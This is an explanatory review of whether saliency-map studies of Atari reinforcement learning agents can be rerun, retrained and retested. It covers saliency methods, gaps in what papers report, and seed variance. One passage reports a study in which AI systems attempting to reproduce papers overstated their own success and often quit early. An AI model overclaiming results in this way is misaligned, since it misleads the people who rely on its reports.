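# Reproducibility of saliency-map studies of reinforcement learning agents

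## What is a saliency map of an agent, and what would reproducing one mean?

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input by how strongly it affects the network's output, and is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the input image. Researchers in computer vision developed these maps to explain image classifiers. If a network labels a photograph as a robin, for example, the map should highlight the bird. Since about 2016, other researchers have made saliency maps for agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error how to act. Most of these agents play old Atari video games. Researchers then use the maps as evidence for claims about the agent, such as that it has learned to aim at a gap in a wall.

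Reproducing a saliency-map study can mean regenerating the same map from the same network, training a second network to see whether its maps look like the first network's, or testing whether the study's claim about the agent is true. These tasks require different materials, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

### Agents, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. At each time step, the agent receives a state (in Atari games, one or more screen images), picks an action such as moving left, and then receives a new state and a reward, a number that in these games comes from the points scored. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) describes the agent's goal as finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action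 for each state, or it may give every action a probability, written π(a|s), and the agent then picks an action at random according to these probabilities.

Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that the total the agent works towards, its return, is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point scored now.

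The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the distinction between value and advantage with the racing game Enduro. The road ahead always affects how many more points the agent can expect, but the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is near. A saliency map of the value and a map of the policy can therefore differ on the same frame, so readers need to know which output a map concerns to interpret it.

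The network begins with random weights, plays, and adjusts the weights in the light of the rewards. In Q-learning the adjustment moves the current estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the step size and s′ is the next state. Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates Q with a neural network. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of state value (the critic).

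Strictly, an agent is the trained network and the rule it uses to pick actions, so two training runs produce two agents even if the code is identical. A seed is the number that initializes the random number generators used in training or evaluation. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in training.

### The Atari test-bed

Most of these studies use the Arcade Learning Environment, which provides a single interface to dozens of emulated Atari 2600 games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores for each brick that disappears. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the other misses.

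The network rarely receives the raw screen, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual preparation. Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames, commonly four or five, so that the agent decides less often. Frame stacking joins the latest frames into one input, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Merging two successive frames is also common, since the console could draw some objects only on every other frame. A recipe in the documentation of the Farama Foundation, which maintains software for these environments, takes the maximum over two frames, skips four, shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four of them. The saliency map scores this prepared input, so with a stack of four frames every screen position has four scores, and whoever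 draws the map has to decide how to merge them.

The original console had no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues tested a program of this kind, which they call the Brute, and proposed sticky actions as a remedy. With sticky actions, the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one with a fixed probability, which was 0.25 in their tests. In Asterix, this reduced the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123.

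Such settings are often encoded in the environment's name. According to the Farama Foundation, versions whose names end in v0 or v5 repeat the previous action 25% of the time, and v4 versions never do. Pong-v0 also draws the length of the frame skip at random, according to the foundation's page on Pong.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found that the saliency of their Pong agent lay mostly on its own paddle and hardly at all on the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a deterministic game by carrying out a precise series of actions. Whether that explanation is possible can depend on the version suffix in the environment's name. The accompanying notebook of the same title (Greydanus, 2017) uses the Breakout-v0 environment, sets the seed to 1 and loads saved weights. If the Pong agent also played a v0 version,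 and if v0 then meant what the documentation now lists, each of the agent's moves had a one-in-four chance of being replaced by the previous one, and a fixed series of actions would often have been disrupted.

### Families of saliency map

Gradient methods, also called Jacobian methods after the matrix of derivatives they use, measure how much an output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Wang and colleagues computed |∇V(s)| for the value and |∇A(s, a)| for the advantage of the best action, both with respect to the input frames, and laid the results over the picture in red. In Enduro, the value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the displayed score. The advantage map was bright when a car was directly in front. Gradients take little compute and have an exact meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues object that a step along the gradient tends to produce an image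 the game would never show, which makes the map hard to interpret.

Perturbation methods alter a region of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. They differ in how they alter the input and how they turn the outputs into scores. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, RISE hides many random parts at once, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs.

Object masking is a perturbation with larger and more meaningful pieces. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, locate each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen, paint the object over with the background colour, and compute

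w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

The result, w, keeps its sign, which is positive if the object raises the value of the action, as a pellet might in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative if the action would be worth more without the object. Someone has to define the objects beforehand.

Relevance propagation treats the output's value as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. One variant passes relevance only to the most active neurons, which makes the map sparser. Researchers can apply any of these methods to successive checkpoints as well as to a finished agent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier and Selder, 2025) does this to follow saliency through training.

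Some agents have a built-in attention mechanism that provides the saliency map. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) pass visual information through a bottleneck that weights parts of the screen, and use the weights as the map. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) add an attention module to an established network and report scores similar to those of the original. Their second design produced maps of higher fidelity, meaning a closer match to what the output depends on, but scored slightly lower. These maps require built-in attention, so applying the method to a published agent that lacks it means training a new agent.

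### The perturbation method step by step

A second team has to match each choice in Greydanus and colleagues' method to get the same saliency map. The method applies the following steps to every frame.

1. Take the current frame I, which in their set-up is a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels, and make a copy A with a Gaussian blur of width 3 over the whole image.
2. Choose a point and build a mask M around it, a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of five pixels that is highest at the point and fades towards 0.
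3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: I′ = I(1 − M) + A·M. The new frame is blurred near the point and practically unchanged far from it.
4. Run the network on I and on I′, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and compute S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².
5. Move the point five pixels along and repeat until the grid covers the frame. Then enlarge the coarse grid of scores to the size of the screen and add it to the picture as a colour.

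Spacing the points five pixels apart reduces their number from 6,400 per frame to 256. The method uses a blur because a plain grey square would add new edges and colours that the network might respond to, whereas blurring a ball only makes its position less certain. A parallel score for the critic, ½(V(I) − V(I′))², gives a second map, normally shown in red beside the policy's blue.

In the formula, π stands for the network's raw outputs, one per action, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose the raw outputs after seeing that they produced sharper maps.

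Suppose a network has three actions and its outputs for some frame are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the area around the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9. The differences are 0.6, 0 and −0.4, their squares are 0.36, 0 and 0.16, and half the sum of the squares is S = 0.26. The first action is still the most probable, though its probability drops from about 63% to 44%.

The score counts changes to all the actions, not only the one the agent chose. In the example, the chosen action accounts for 0.18 of the total and the third action, which the agent was not going to take, for the remaining 0.08. A region can therefore be bright because it changes the ranking of actions the agent would not have taken, a weakness that the later method SARFA was designed to remove. Because the score uses raw outputs, it can also be high when the action probabilities stay the same. If the blur had raised all three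 outputs by 0.5, the probabilities would not have changed, but S would have been 0.375, higher than in the example. The scale of the score also depends on the network, since doubling every output quadruples S. Comparing the brightness of two agents' maps therefore requires some rule for putting them on one scale.

### Rerun, retrain, retest

A rerun repeats an analysis with the original checkpoint and code, and with either the same frames or the game version and seed that will regenerate them. A successful rerun establishes that the published map came from that network by that method. Greydanus and colleagues supplied the main materials for a rerun on their code page, *visualize atari*, which offers pretrained models for both the strong agents in the paper and the deliberately overfit ones. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook from a separate saliency toolkit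 called XAITK, is meant to reproduce the Breakout results through the toolkit's own interface. This goes slightly beyond a plain rerun because the saliency code is new.

Retraining means training a new agent from the published description and repeating the analysis on it, so the description has to be complete. For their A3C agents, Greydanus and colleagues give the network layers, learning rate (0.0001), discount factor (0.99), optimiser, training length (40 million frames) and number of parallel processes (20). Even a complete description does not reproduce the same weights, because the parallel processes update shared weights without waiting for one another, and the order of the updates depends on machine timing. The new maps will differ from the old ones in detail, so the second team has to decide beforehand how similar they must be to count as agreement. It also has to choose which checkpoint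 to analyse. Machado and colleagues show learning curves in the game Centipede that rise and then fall sharply, and some studies report the best agent found during training while others report the last.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Machado and colleagues estimate that the usual 200 million frames amount to about 38 days of real-time play. But retraining provides evidence that the maps result from the training recipe and are not a quirk of one run.

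A retest checks the explanatory claim itself against new evidence, such as evidence from a changed version of the game, so the claim must be precise enough to be shown wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend a fixed form for such claims: a set of concepts is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, they write that the bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in manoeuvres that send the ball towards it. By contrast, a claim they found in earlier work was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest mistook a diver for an enemy. That claim is hard to test until somebody specifies what the agent would do differently if it had not made the mistake.

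A map from Atrey and colleagues' own Breakout agent shows how much these levels can differ. It covers a frame in which the ball has opened a tunnel through the wall, and it is bright around the tunnel. The calculation has no random step, so a rerun with the same checkpoint, frame and settings produces the same bright patch. The map also correctly identified pixels that affect the agent's outputs, since changing them changed the outputs. But the brightness did not follow the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which contradicts the natural interpretation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

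Retraining would not have exposed the mistake, because ten new agents might all show a bright gap in their saliency maps and all fail the test when the bricks are moved. Greydanus and colleagues had described a similar patch at the far left of the wall. It appeared in the critic's map within 20 frames and lasted for the next 70, and they interpreted it as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". The failed test makes their interpretation doubtful, but refuting it would take the same test on their checkpoint, because their agent had a different network, with a memory that Atrey and colleagues' agent lacked.

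### Why agents are harder to reproduce than image classifiers

Researchers train an image classifier on one fixed set of labelled pictures and test it on another, so two laboratories can train separate classifiers on the same pictures and compare their saliency maps on the same test photograph. Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed training set or test set.

The agent generates its own training data. Its weights determine its moves, the moves determine which frames come next, and training on those frames changes the weights. Very small differences can therefore make two training runs diverge. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions, in states worth about 15 on average. Noise of a fraction of one per cent can reverse the order of the two actions, after which the runs collect different experience.

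Publishing the whole stream of experience along with the recipe might not solve this problem. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two networks of the same design with different initial weights. Only one played the game, but both learned from its experience, in the same batches and order. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been sufficient for the active one, except in easy games such as Pong. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. In another variant, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained agent, which then stopped learning and only supplied data. The copy kept learning from that data, and its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

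Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to actions that seldom occur in the data. A network easily overestimates the value of these actions. An agent that plays for itself tries them, gets a worse result than predicted and corrects the estimate, but a passive agent never gets that correction. The 75% figure compares an active agent with a passive one, so it does not show how far two ordinary retrained agents would disagree. It does show that training on the same data in the same order is not enough to replace the original checkpoint.

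Choosing the frames on which to compare agents is similarly difficult. Greydanus and colleagues drew their conclusions about strong agents from videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, that the agents played themselves. A retrained agent will play different episodes, and if it never opens a tunnel, those episodes will contain no tunnel frames to compare. One solution is to use a shared set of frames, as Nikulin and colleagues did when they scored their maps on Atari-HEAD, a collection of human play. Every agent then receives the same images, but some may show situations that a given agent would never reach, where training has not shaped its outputs. Using frames from each agent's own play avoids that problem but mixes differences in saliency with differences in play. A claim such as "the agent aims at tunnels" also concerns behavior over hundreds of frames, so even a perfect match on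 single images would test only part of it.

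## Do the papers report enough to train the same agent again?

Some of the influential saliency papers report enough for a second team to train a similar agent. But none of the papers examined here includes everything needed to train the agent in the same way and confirm that it plays as well as the original. This evidence comes from the papers and their code pages because there appears to be no published audit of how saliency studies report training.

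The four papers considered here build on one another. Greydanus and colleagues trained Atari agents and used saliency maps to explain their behavior. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the SARFA method and tried it on those agents. Atrey and colleagues tested explanations like those Greydanus and colleagues had offered. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' method with three others. Because the four papers were picked for their influence, they cannot show how often papers in the field report enough to train the same agent again, but they do show where the gaps tend to be.

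To retrain an agent, a team needs the learning algorithm and the code that implements it, the length of training, the exact version of the game, and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. It also needs the original agent's score as a target, and it needs to know how many agents the first team trained and how that team picked the one in the paper.

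The table covers the three papers whose authors trained their own Atari agents. "Not in the paper" means the item is in neither the main text nor the appendices, though it may be in the linked code.

| Item | Greydanus and colleagues | Atrey and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and code base | Algorithm (A3C) in the paper; training program only on the code page | In the paper: A2C from OpenAI Baselines | In the paper: DQN from OpenAI Baselines |
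| Hyperparameters | Main ones in the paper; the rest only in the code | In the paper, as a table | Not in the paper |
| Training length | In the paper: 40 million frames | In the paper: 40 million "iterations" | Not in the paper |
| Agents and seeds | Not in the paper; evaluation seed only in the code | Not in the paper | Four agents, one per game, in the paper; seeds not in the paper |
| Score reached | Pong win rate in the paper; one Breakout episode only in the code | No final score in the paper | Described in words only |
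| Game version | Breakout version only in the code | In the paper: ToyBox | Not in the paper |
| Sticky actions | Not in the paper | No setting in the paper, which calls the games deterministic | Not in the paper |
| Trained checkpoint | On the code page, for some agents | None mentioned in the paper | None mentioned in the paper |
| Saliency code | Linked in the paper | Linked in the paper | Linked in the paper |

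All three teams published their saliency code. The details missing from the papers are mostly about the agent, so other researchers can usually apply the same saliency method but may have to apply it to a different kind of network.

### Hyperparameters and units

Greydanus and colleagues describe their network in detail. It has four convolutional layers with 32 filters each, followed by a memory layer (an LSTM) with 256 units. They also give the learning rate, discount factor and optimiser. They don't give the frame skip or the number of steps each parallel A3C process plays before it updates the shared weights. They also omit the size of the entropy bonus, a small reward that most versions of A3C add to keep the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent does not settle on one action too early.

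A reader can probably recover these values from code. According to *visualize atari*, the pretrained models came from "this repo" with default hyperparameters. This is most likely baby-a3c, a training program of about 180 lines by Greydanus (2017). However, the defaults depend on the version of the program. In a later version, Greydanus replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a simpler memory cell that he reports performs equally well with fewer parameters. He directs users of older software to earlier versions, which have different pretrained models. A team that ran the later version with its defaults would therefore train a different network from the one in the paper.

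The paper also describes a second training recipe, in much less detail. Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether saliency maps could expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reasons. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents received the same training with random values in those pixels. They stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level.

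A team repeating this from scratch would need the size and brightness of the hint pixels, the learning rate for this kind of training, and a rule for which agent plays the game while the frames are collected. A figure shows the pixels, but the text specifies none of these. The expert is itself a trained agent, so any difference between the original expert and a new one would carry over to the agents that learn from it.

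Atrey and colleagues list their settings in a table, which at first looks sufficient. They used A2C, a variant of A3C in which the parallel copies of the game wait for one another before each update, and they took it from OpenAI Baselines, a public library of reinforcement learning programs. One row of the table gives a "policy function coefficient" of 0.01. A2C normally minimises a loss of the form

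L = L_policy + 0.5 · L_value − 0.01 · H

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities. In Baselines, 0.01 is the usual weight of the entropy bonus, and the policy term has no separate weight, so the label is probably a slip. A reader who took it literally would multiply the policy term by 0.01, which would leave the value term with fifty times its weight.

The training length is also ambiguous. The table gives it as 40 million iterations, but an iteration could be a frame, a decision by the agent or an update of the weights. With a frame skip of four, 40 million decisions would cover 160 million frames. If each update used 80 decisions, 40 million updates would require 3.2 billion decisions, which is hard to believe for a study of this kind. The unit is most likely decisions, because the Baselines library counts training length that way. The table also omits the number of parallel games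 and the number of steps between updates. Atrey and colleagues state that they used the default hyperparameters, so a reader can look up both settings if the right version of the library is still available.

Atrey and colleagues do not give a seed for their A2C agents. A seed would have been more useful for these agents than for Greydanus and colleagues' A3C agents, because A2C removes the dependence on machine timing that makes A3C runs unrepeatable. With the same seed, hardware and software, a second run might come close to the first.

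### The game and the reward

Greydanus and colleagues say their games came from OpenAI Gym but do not give the version of each game, and their notebook gives it only for Breakout. The version of Pong is unknown, although their explanation of how the Pong agent plays depends on it. The later version of baby-a3c lists results for Pong-v4, so the explanation is still possible if the agent in the paper was also trained on v4.

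Atrey and colleagues trained on ToyBox, a collection of reimplemented Atari games whose state experimenters can set directly. They describe both games, Breakout and the maze game Amidar, as deterministic, which suggests that they did not use sticky actions. One of their hypotheses was that the Amidar agent had built a lookup table linking the displayed score to its next action. An agent can rely on such a table only if the game unfolds in nearly the same way every time. A team that retrained the agent with sticky actions might therefore never see the behaviour that the hypothesis was meant to explain.

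Huber and colleagues changed the reward. Their agents received the change in game score since the last state, scaled "such that the minimal possible reward is 1". Taken literally this cannot be right, because most steps in these games score nothing and should earn a reward of 0. They presumably mean the smallest reward above zero, which gives

r = (new score − old score) / m

where m is the smallest number of points a player can gain at once. The paper does not list m for each game, but a reader can work it out from the rules. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points, so m is 10. In Breakout, the cheapest brick is worth 1 point, so m is 1.

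It is harder to tell whether any limit on the reward remained. The original DQN recipe clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, the first ghost the player eats is worth 200 points, 20 times as much as a pellet, but with clipping each earns a reward of 1. An agent trained without clipping therefore has an extra incentive to track ghosts, which alone could make its saliency maps differ from those of an agent trained with clipping.

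Scaling seems to have replaced clipping, since Huber and colleagues present the change as a departure from the original recipe that improved their agents. The only numerical evidence they give, action values of around 50 in some Ms. Pac-Man states, doesn't confirm this, because with the usual discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 can add up to as much as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A reader with a little knowledge of the games can therefore rebuild the reward function from the text, but only by assuming that scaling replaced clipping.

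The choice of m also affects the benchmark's numbers directly. Huber and colleagues score saliency maps with an insertion metric, which starts from a fully obscured frame, reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how the network's output recovers. When the output is the action value, they divide it by its value on the original frame. If every reward were c times as large, the values would be too, and c would cancel:

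cQ(s′, a) / cQ(s, a) = Q(s′, a) / Q(s, a)

They do not divide the advantage in this way, so the result still depends on c. A team that used m = 1 instead of 10 in Ms. Pac-Man would get advantage scores about ten times as large, even if its agent played identically.

In the rest of their short training description, Huber and colleagues name the algorithm, the library and the four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout). They do not give the learning rate, the training length or any other hyperparameter, and unlike Atrey and colleagues they do not state that they kept the defaults. For the saliency methods, by contrast, they tested 4,918 combinations of settings and list the best ones with their scores and running times. A journal version, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), may give the missing training details.

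The agent's training could affect this benchmark more than usual. The insertion metric feeds the network frames that are entirely black or filled with random noise, which would never occur in play. Huber and colleagues report that some of their agents assigned strongly negative values to such frames, which made some of the average scores negative. Reward during training has little effect on how a network responds to these frames, so a retrained agent could play just as well and still produce different scores.

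### The score to match, and the number of agents

A published score lets a second team check whether its training worked. Greydanus and colleagues report that their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, which is a usable target. For Breakout and Space Invaders, they state only that the agents exceeded human baselines by a significant margin.

The notebook adds one Breakout result, an episode in which the loaded agent scored 354. Greydanus's figures for the later version of baby-a3c suggest that 354 would be a poor target for a second team. After 40 million frames, that program's agents averaged 140 in Breakout, with a stated margin of 20. The two figures come from agents with different memory cells and possibly different game settings, and one is a single episode while the other is an average. A difference in sticky actions is unlikely to explain the gap, because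 the lower figure comes from the v4 game, which should be slightly easier if the suffixes meant then what they mean now. A new agent that averaged 140 might be as good as the original, if 354 was a lucky episode, or it might be much weaker, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

The same figures show how much an uncertain training length can matter. Between 40 and 80 million frames, the average rose from 140 to 190 in Breakout and from 470 to 550 in Space Invaders. In Pong it barely changed, from 18.2 to 17.9. Confusing frames with decisions might therefore produce a clearly different agent in Breakout, though it might do no harm in Pong.

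Atrey and colleagues plot reward over the first 1,000 steps of Amidar but give no final score for either game. They call their choice of model arbitrary because their paper is about methods of testing explanations. That is a fair defence of the method, which should work on any competent agent, but it is less convincing for their Breakout result, in which the saliency around a tunnel did not follow the tunnel when the bricks moved. If the agent was strong, this result would count against the usual claim that successful agents learn to aim at tunnels, but a weak agent might behave this way just because it had not learned the game well. Readers need the final score to judge how strong the agent was.

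Huber and colleagues chose their games partly by how well DQN plays them. They write that it does very well in Breakout and Space Invaders and badly in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, but they give no scores. If another team trained a Frostbite agent that also played badly, they could not tell whether it was as bad as the original or bad in the same way.

Papers also often omit the number of agents. Beylier and Selder observe that earlier studies typically made maps for a single trained or half-trained agent, on a few states, and interpreted them by eye. Huber and colleagues used one agent for each of four games. Atrey and colleagues refer to "an agent" without stating how many they trained. Greydanus and colleagues mention that "several" of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the corridors instead of the Pac-Man figure, but do not state how many agents they examined or how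 many behaved differently.

If a paper reports one agent and the team trained only that one, the saliency map could be peculiar to that run. If the team trained several and published the best, another team that retrained the agent correctly would probably get a lower score. For example, if the published agent was the best of five, a sixth run with the same recipe would have only a one-in-six chance of beating it. Without the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them, the second team cannot tell a normal shortfall from an error in its own set-up.

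### Working with the original agent

Most of these gaps do not matter for a rerun if a checkpoint was released, because the weights already reflect every undocumented choice. But the models in the *visualize atari* repository do not include the agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro badly. Greydanus and colleagues write, for example, that the Enduro agent attended to the distant mountains instead of a nearby car. To check such claims, a second team would have to train new agents, which might not fail in the same way.

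Puri and colleagues used the Atari agents and code that Greydanus and colleagues had released instead of training their own agents, and made their saliency maps on the frames that came with the code. Any difference between the two teams' maps must therefore come from the saliency methods. But because the Atari examples in both papers come from the same agents, an object that both methods highlight is evidence only about those agents. It does not show that other agents trained by the same recipe would attend to that object.

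A paper that reuses an agent still has to describe its analysis. Puri and colleagues define SARFA in terms of action values, Q(s, a), and say they assume only access to this function. But the Atari agents they reuse are A3C agents, which produce a policy and a state value but no action values. The policy's raw outputs are the obvious substitute, but Puri and colleagues do not explain which output they used, so a reader has to check the code.

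Their board-game experiments have similar gaps. For chess, they used Stockfish 10, a program that combines hand-written rules for judging positions with a search through possible moves. It involves no training, so the version number largely identifies the agent, as a checkpoint would for a trained one. But the value Stockfish gives a move also depends on how far ahead it searches, and the paper gives no search depth or time limit. For Go, they used a pretrained agent from the MiniGo project without identifying the model. An appendix adds chess maps from an agent called LeelaZero, but links to Leela Zero, which plays Go. They presumably meant Leela Chess Zero, a related but separate project, but they don't identify the weights they used.

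Other teams have also released agents. The code page for Nikulin and colleagues' attention agents mentions trained models and was last updated in December 2020.

Old code and checkpoints can be difficult to run. *visualize atari* requires PyTorch 0.2, an early version of the library that defines and runs the network. When Greydanus moved baby-a3c to PyTorch 0.4, he also changed the set of pretrained models. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) is a reproducibility study of an earlier paper with that title. The method it examines traces an agent's decisions back to its training data instead of producing saliency maps. The team reproducing the work found that the original paper omitted relevant hyperparameters, library dependencies and details of the training and evaluation loops. The original code was fairly easy to understand and adapt, but the team needed Mujoco-py, a simulation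 library that was no longer supported, and installing it required third-party compilers and manual fixes. This suggests that code can compensate for an incomplete paper if the software it depends on still runs.

### Comparison with the wider field

Reviews of explainable reinforcement learning give little help in estimating how common these gaps are. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes with an online collection of open-source code, sorted by type of method, which helps readers find an implementation. Readers cannot use the collection to work out what share of papers release code unless it also counts the papers without code, and a link to a saliency program does not mean that the agent's weights or training settings are also available.

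In a 2018 talk on reproducible reinforcement learning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Joelle Pineau reported an older count, covering 50 papers on reinforcement learning in general. About 90% gave the hyperparameters of their own method, 60% gave those of the methods they compared it with, and 55% linked to code. Only 20% explained how they had chosen the hyperparameters. Habits may have changed since. The figures also show only whether a paper included an item, not whether the item was sufficient. Atrey and colleagues would count among the 90%, despite the ambiguous training length and the doubtful label in their table.

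The low figure for reporting how authors chose their hyperparameters matters for saliency studies because a team could try several settings and keep the agent whose maps looked clearest. The published settings would then be accurate, but the agent would be untypical. Nothing in the four papers suggests that this happened, but none of them describes a procedure for choosing the agents' settings that would rule it out. Atrey and colleagues used the default settings, which leaves less room for this kind of selection.

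*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI systems can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Each of four systems attempted the same 100 papers, which were divided into tiers called Run, Retrain and Reimplement, and an audit confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts. Reported recoveries of the chosen number fell from 14 of 34 papers in the Run tier to 9 of 33 in Retrain and 4 of 33 in Reimplement. This fits the expectation that success is rarer when more of the work has to be redone.

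The results are only indirect evidence about reporting, since the papers come from machine learning in general and each tier contains different papers. In failed attempts, the systems used on average only 29% of the available computing time, so many of these attempts may have failed because the systems stopped early rather than because the papers left something out. The systems also judged their own success poorly. They claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 runs, while the audit confirmed 73, and their errors included both false claims of success and successes they missed. A team that retrains an Atari agent without a published score for comparison has to make the same judgement with less information.

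## How much does the explanation change when the training changes?

A team that retrains an Atari agent from an incomplete description has to guess some settings, which can change the explanation as well as the score. Beylier and Selder trained several hundred agents and measured how much of each agent's saliency fell on objects such as the ball or the bricks. Changing the algorithm, one of its hyperparameters or the reward moved saliency from one object to another, in some cases with little difference in score. Agents that differed only in their seed had similar saliency on each object when averaged over many frames, but this does not show whether an interpretation of a single frame would hold after retraining.

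### Scores and behaviour

Researchers first documented the problem in agents' scores. In one experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained all ten with the TRPO algorithm, changing only the random seed, and averaged the learning curves in two groups of five. The two averages were so far apart that a t-test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as evidence that two algorithms differ. This was a single split, so it does not show how often five seeds mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that none of the deep reinforcement learning papers in Henderson and colleagues' review used more than five seeds.

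The choice of implementation also mattered. With the same hyperparameters, TRPO reached an average return of 1,939 in HalfCheetah with its original code, 834 with the rllab library and 205 with OpenAI Baselines. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimiser for the value estimate. Henderson and colleagues also found that multiplying the reward by a factor below 0.01 could stop another algorithm, DDPG, from learning.

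Agents with matching returns can still behave differently. In Swimmer, the agent is supposed to propel a jointed body through a liquid, but it can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing what the agent does as well as its return.

Their tasks were not Atari games, but Atari studies also differ in their training setups. Machado and colleagues found that some teams end a training episode when the agent loses a life and others only when the game is over. Some early work measured training in episodes, which gives more data to agents that learn quickly, because good players survive longer. Teams also report frame skipping inconsistently. Without sticky actions, an agent may get a high score without using the screen, as the Brute did.

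Clary, Foley and colleagues measured the variation in Atari scores directly in *Let's Play Again* (2019). They trained 150 agents with the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, using ten seeds for each combination of three algorithms (A2C, PPO and ACKTR) and five games. Each agent then played its game 100 times, without sticky actions. Two of the team, Clary and Jensen, also worked on Atrey and colleagues' study of saliency claims.

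Much of the variation was between games played by the same agent. In Breakout, PPO agents averaged 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents formed two clusters, and few games ended near the overall mean of 2,425, which fell between them. In Space Invaders, by contrast, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents, which points to differences between seeds.

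A second team therefore needs the distribution of the original agent's scores, and running a trained agent for another hundred games takes much less computation than training a new one. The two clusters in Q\*bert also suggest that when an agent's games tend to go one of two ways, a saliency study based on a few episodes may explain only one of them.

### Turning saliency maps into a profile

None of these experiments measured saliency. To compare many agents, Beylier and Selder reduce each agent's saliency maps to an attention profile, which they call the h-profile. It gives each named object's share of the saliency, averaged over many inputs. "Attention" here means measured saliency, since their Atari agents have no built-in attention mechanism.

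All their Atari agents use the same network up to the output: three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 neurons. The calculation applies relevance propagation twice. The first pass starts at the output and divides its relevance among the 512 neurons. Beylier and Selder keep the smallest set of neurons that together hold at least 90% of it. The second pass starts from each of these neurons in turn, traces its relevance back to the pixels and adds up the pixels belonging to each object. The value for an object o is then

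h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ,ₖ(x)

where N is the number of inputs, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output for input x, and Rₒ,ₖ(x) is the part of that neuron's relevance that lands on the object.

Suppose that, for one input, two neurons remain after the first pass, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. For the first neuron, 0.5 of its relevance comes from the ball and 0.2 from the bricks. For the second, 0.1 comes from the ball and 0.8 from the bricks. The ball's relevance is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, and the bricks' is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36. The bricks have slightly higher relevance, although the more relevant neuron responds mainly to the ball.

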